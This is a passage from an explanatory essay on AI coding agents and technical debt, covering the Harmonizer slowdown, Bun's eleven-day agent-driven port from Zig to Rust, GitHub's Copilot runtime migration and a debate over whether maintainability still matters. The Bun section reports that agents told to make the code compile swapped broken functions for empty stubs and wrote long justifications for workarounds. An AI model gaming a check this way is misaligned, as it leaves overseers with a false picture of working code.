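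Torgunakova and Turner (2026), in *7 signs your team is losing control of your AI-built app*, give an example from their own consultancy, Evil Martians. A designer had an agent build Harmonizer, a tool that generates colour palettes. The tool became slow as it grew, and asking the agent to speed it up didn't help. An engineer found that the calculations were mixed into the code that draws the screen. Whenever the mouse passed over a colour, the whole grid redrew, and recalculating a palette took 200 milliseconds, or about 12 frames of smooth animation. He moved the calculations into a background process, and the tool then ran at 60 frames a second.

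The engineer kept the product but changed its structure, while 37signals kept the designers' ideas and often discarded all of their code. In both cases, the agent's version had already shown that the feature was worth having, which used to take a lot of work to find out.

All of these people sell cleanup and see only the projects that got into trouble, so their accounts are good evidence of what goes wrong but not of how often it does.

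### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

Jarred Sumner's program for running JavaScript, Bun, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to port it, working on nothing else, so he would never have done it that way.

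Instead, he used agents for 11 days in May 2026. The tokens cost about $165,000, or roughly 31 cents per line of Zig. He was using an early version of Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

He first spent three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and had a guide written from this. Agents then traced how long each piece of data needs to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents translated all 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections.

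When the agents had finished, none of the code worked. It had about 16,000 compiler errors once they had untangled the dependencies between modules. When told to get the code to compile, some agents replaced the broken functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds, until Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any that needed a paragraph of justification.

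The agents then used the failing tests to find what was still missing. Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks and is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig one. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and Sumner merged the port when every test passed on every platform.

By July, users had found 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, an `assert` check runs in every version of the program. Rust's compiler leaves `debug_assert!`, and any code inside it, out of the version that users get. One of these checks contained the step that registers a file for live reloading, so live reloading worked on the developers' machines but broke for some users. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig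 release.

The most important decision for maintainability was to change as little as possible. Sumner wanted the Rust code to follow the Zig closely so that the team would still know its way around, and he reports that it does. As a result, the Rust code has about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, the keyword that switches off some of Rust's memory checks. He plans to reduce that number later. The port removed a whole class of bug and left the architecture roughly unchanged.

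GitHub rewrote the Copilot runtime, the harness behind its coding agent, more gradually. The team moved it from TypeScript to Rust one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the migration (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, puts the cost at roughly $120,000 in tokens over 14.5 weeks. He notes that no person read all 800,000 lines of the result, and that colleagues did more of the work than GitHub's headline about a single engineer implied.

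### Does debt still matter?

Rewrites like these have convinced some programmers that they can worry less about design mistakes, since a wrong choice might take only two weeks to reverse. Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded that Bun could be rewritten in almost any language within a week or two, and that Rust itself is now expendable. Engineer's Codex argues that agents are especially good at rewrites because the old program serves as the specification.

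In *AI should help us produce better code*, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about working with agents, draws a stricter conclusion from the same fall in costs. He points out that much technical debt is simple but tedious to fix, such as a wrong name chosen early on, two features that do nearly the same job, or a file that has grown to several thousand lines. Developers used to live with these problems because the repair took days. Now an agent can do it in the background, and the developer accepts or discards the result. Willison concludes that "shipping worse code with agents is a choice".

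Edwards-Alexander's giant file matches an item on that list almost word for word, and an agent repaired it for a few dollars at most prices. But leaving the file as it was became a choice only once he had noticed it. The designers at 37signals couldn't have chosen better code because they didn't know anything was wrong with theirs. Willison's claim holds for teams that have somebody who can recognise the fault and managers who allow time to fix it. OpenAI's engineers had both, and still spent a fifth of each week on cleanup before they automated it.

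Ayende holds the older view that maintainability matters as much as ever. One of his reasons is that a rewrite loses context, which he considers far more valuable than the code. If a developer spends a week steering an agent until a feature behaves exactly as it should, and another agent regenerates the module from scratch six months later, the small corrections are lost unless somebody wrote them down. He also doesn't trust agents to review other agents, because someone still has to state precisely what the system should do.

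Bun's rewrite seems to contradict him on reviewing agents, but it fits his point about precision. Its reviewers could compare each file with the Zig original, and a million checks defined what the program should do. Few projects sent for cleanup have anything like that. Ulam Labs, a firm quoted in Slashdot's *The Software Engineers Paid To Fix Vibe Coded Messes*, lists "no tests" first when describing its typical customer. Rewrites are therefore cheapest for code that people have already maintained well.

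A faithful port also keeps the design debt. If an agent translated the web shop into Rust, it would reproduce all three copies of the discount calculation. Every test would pass, but somebody would still have to notice the copies and merge them.

Hidden behaviour is the main risk in older systems, and even Engineer's Codex concedes that agents tend to miss it. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software engineering researcher Arie van Deursen responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a target of a million lines of code per engineer per month. He calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months, and he worries about board members in government and finance who would love to believe it.

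Sumner's port beat the advertisement's target, adding more than a million lines in 11 days. But he had written the original and could use the test suite to check the rest. At a bank whose payment system dates from the 1980s, the people who knew why it rounds a certain way may have retired. Engineers would then have to rediscover the rule before an agent could deliberately preserve it.
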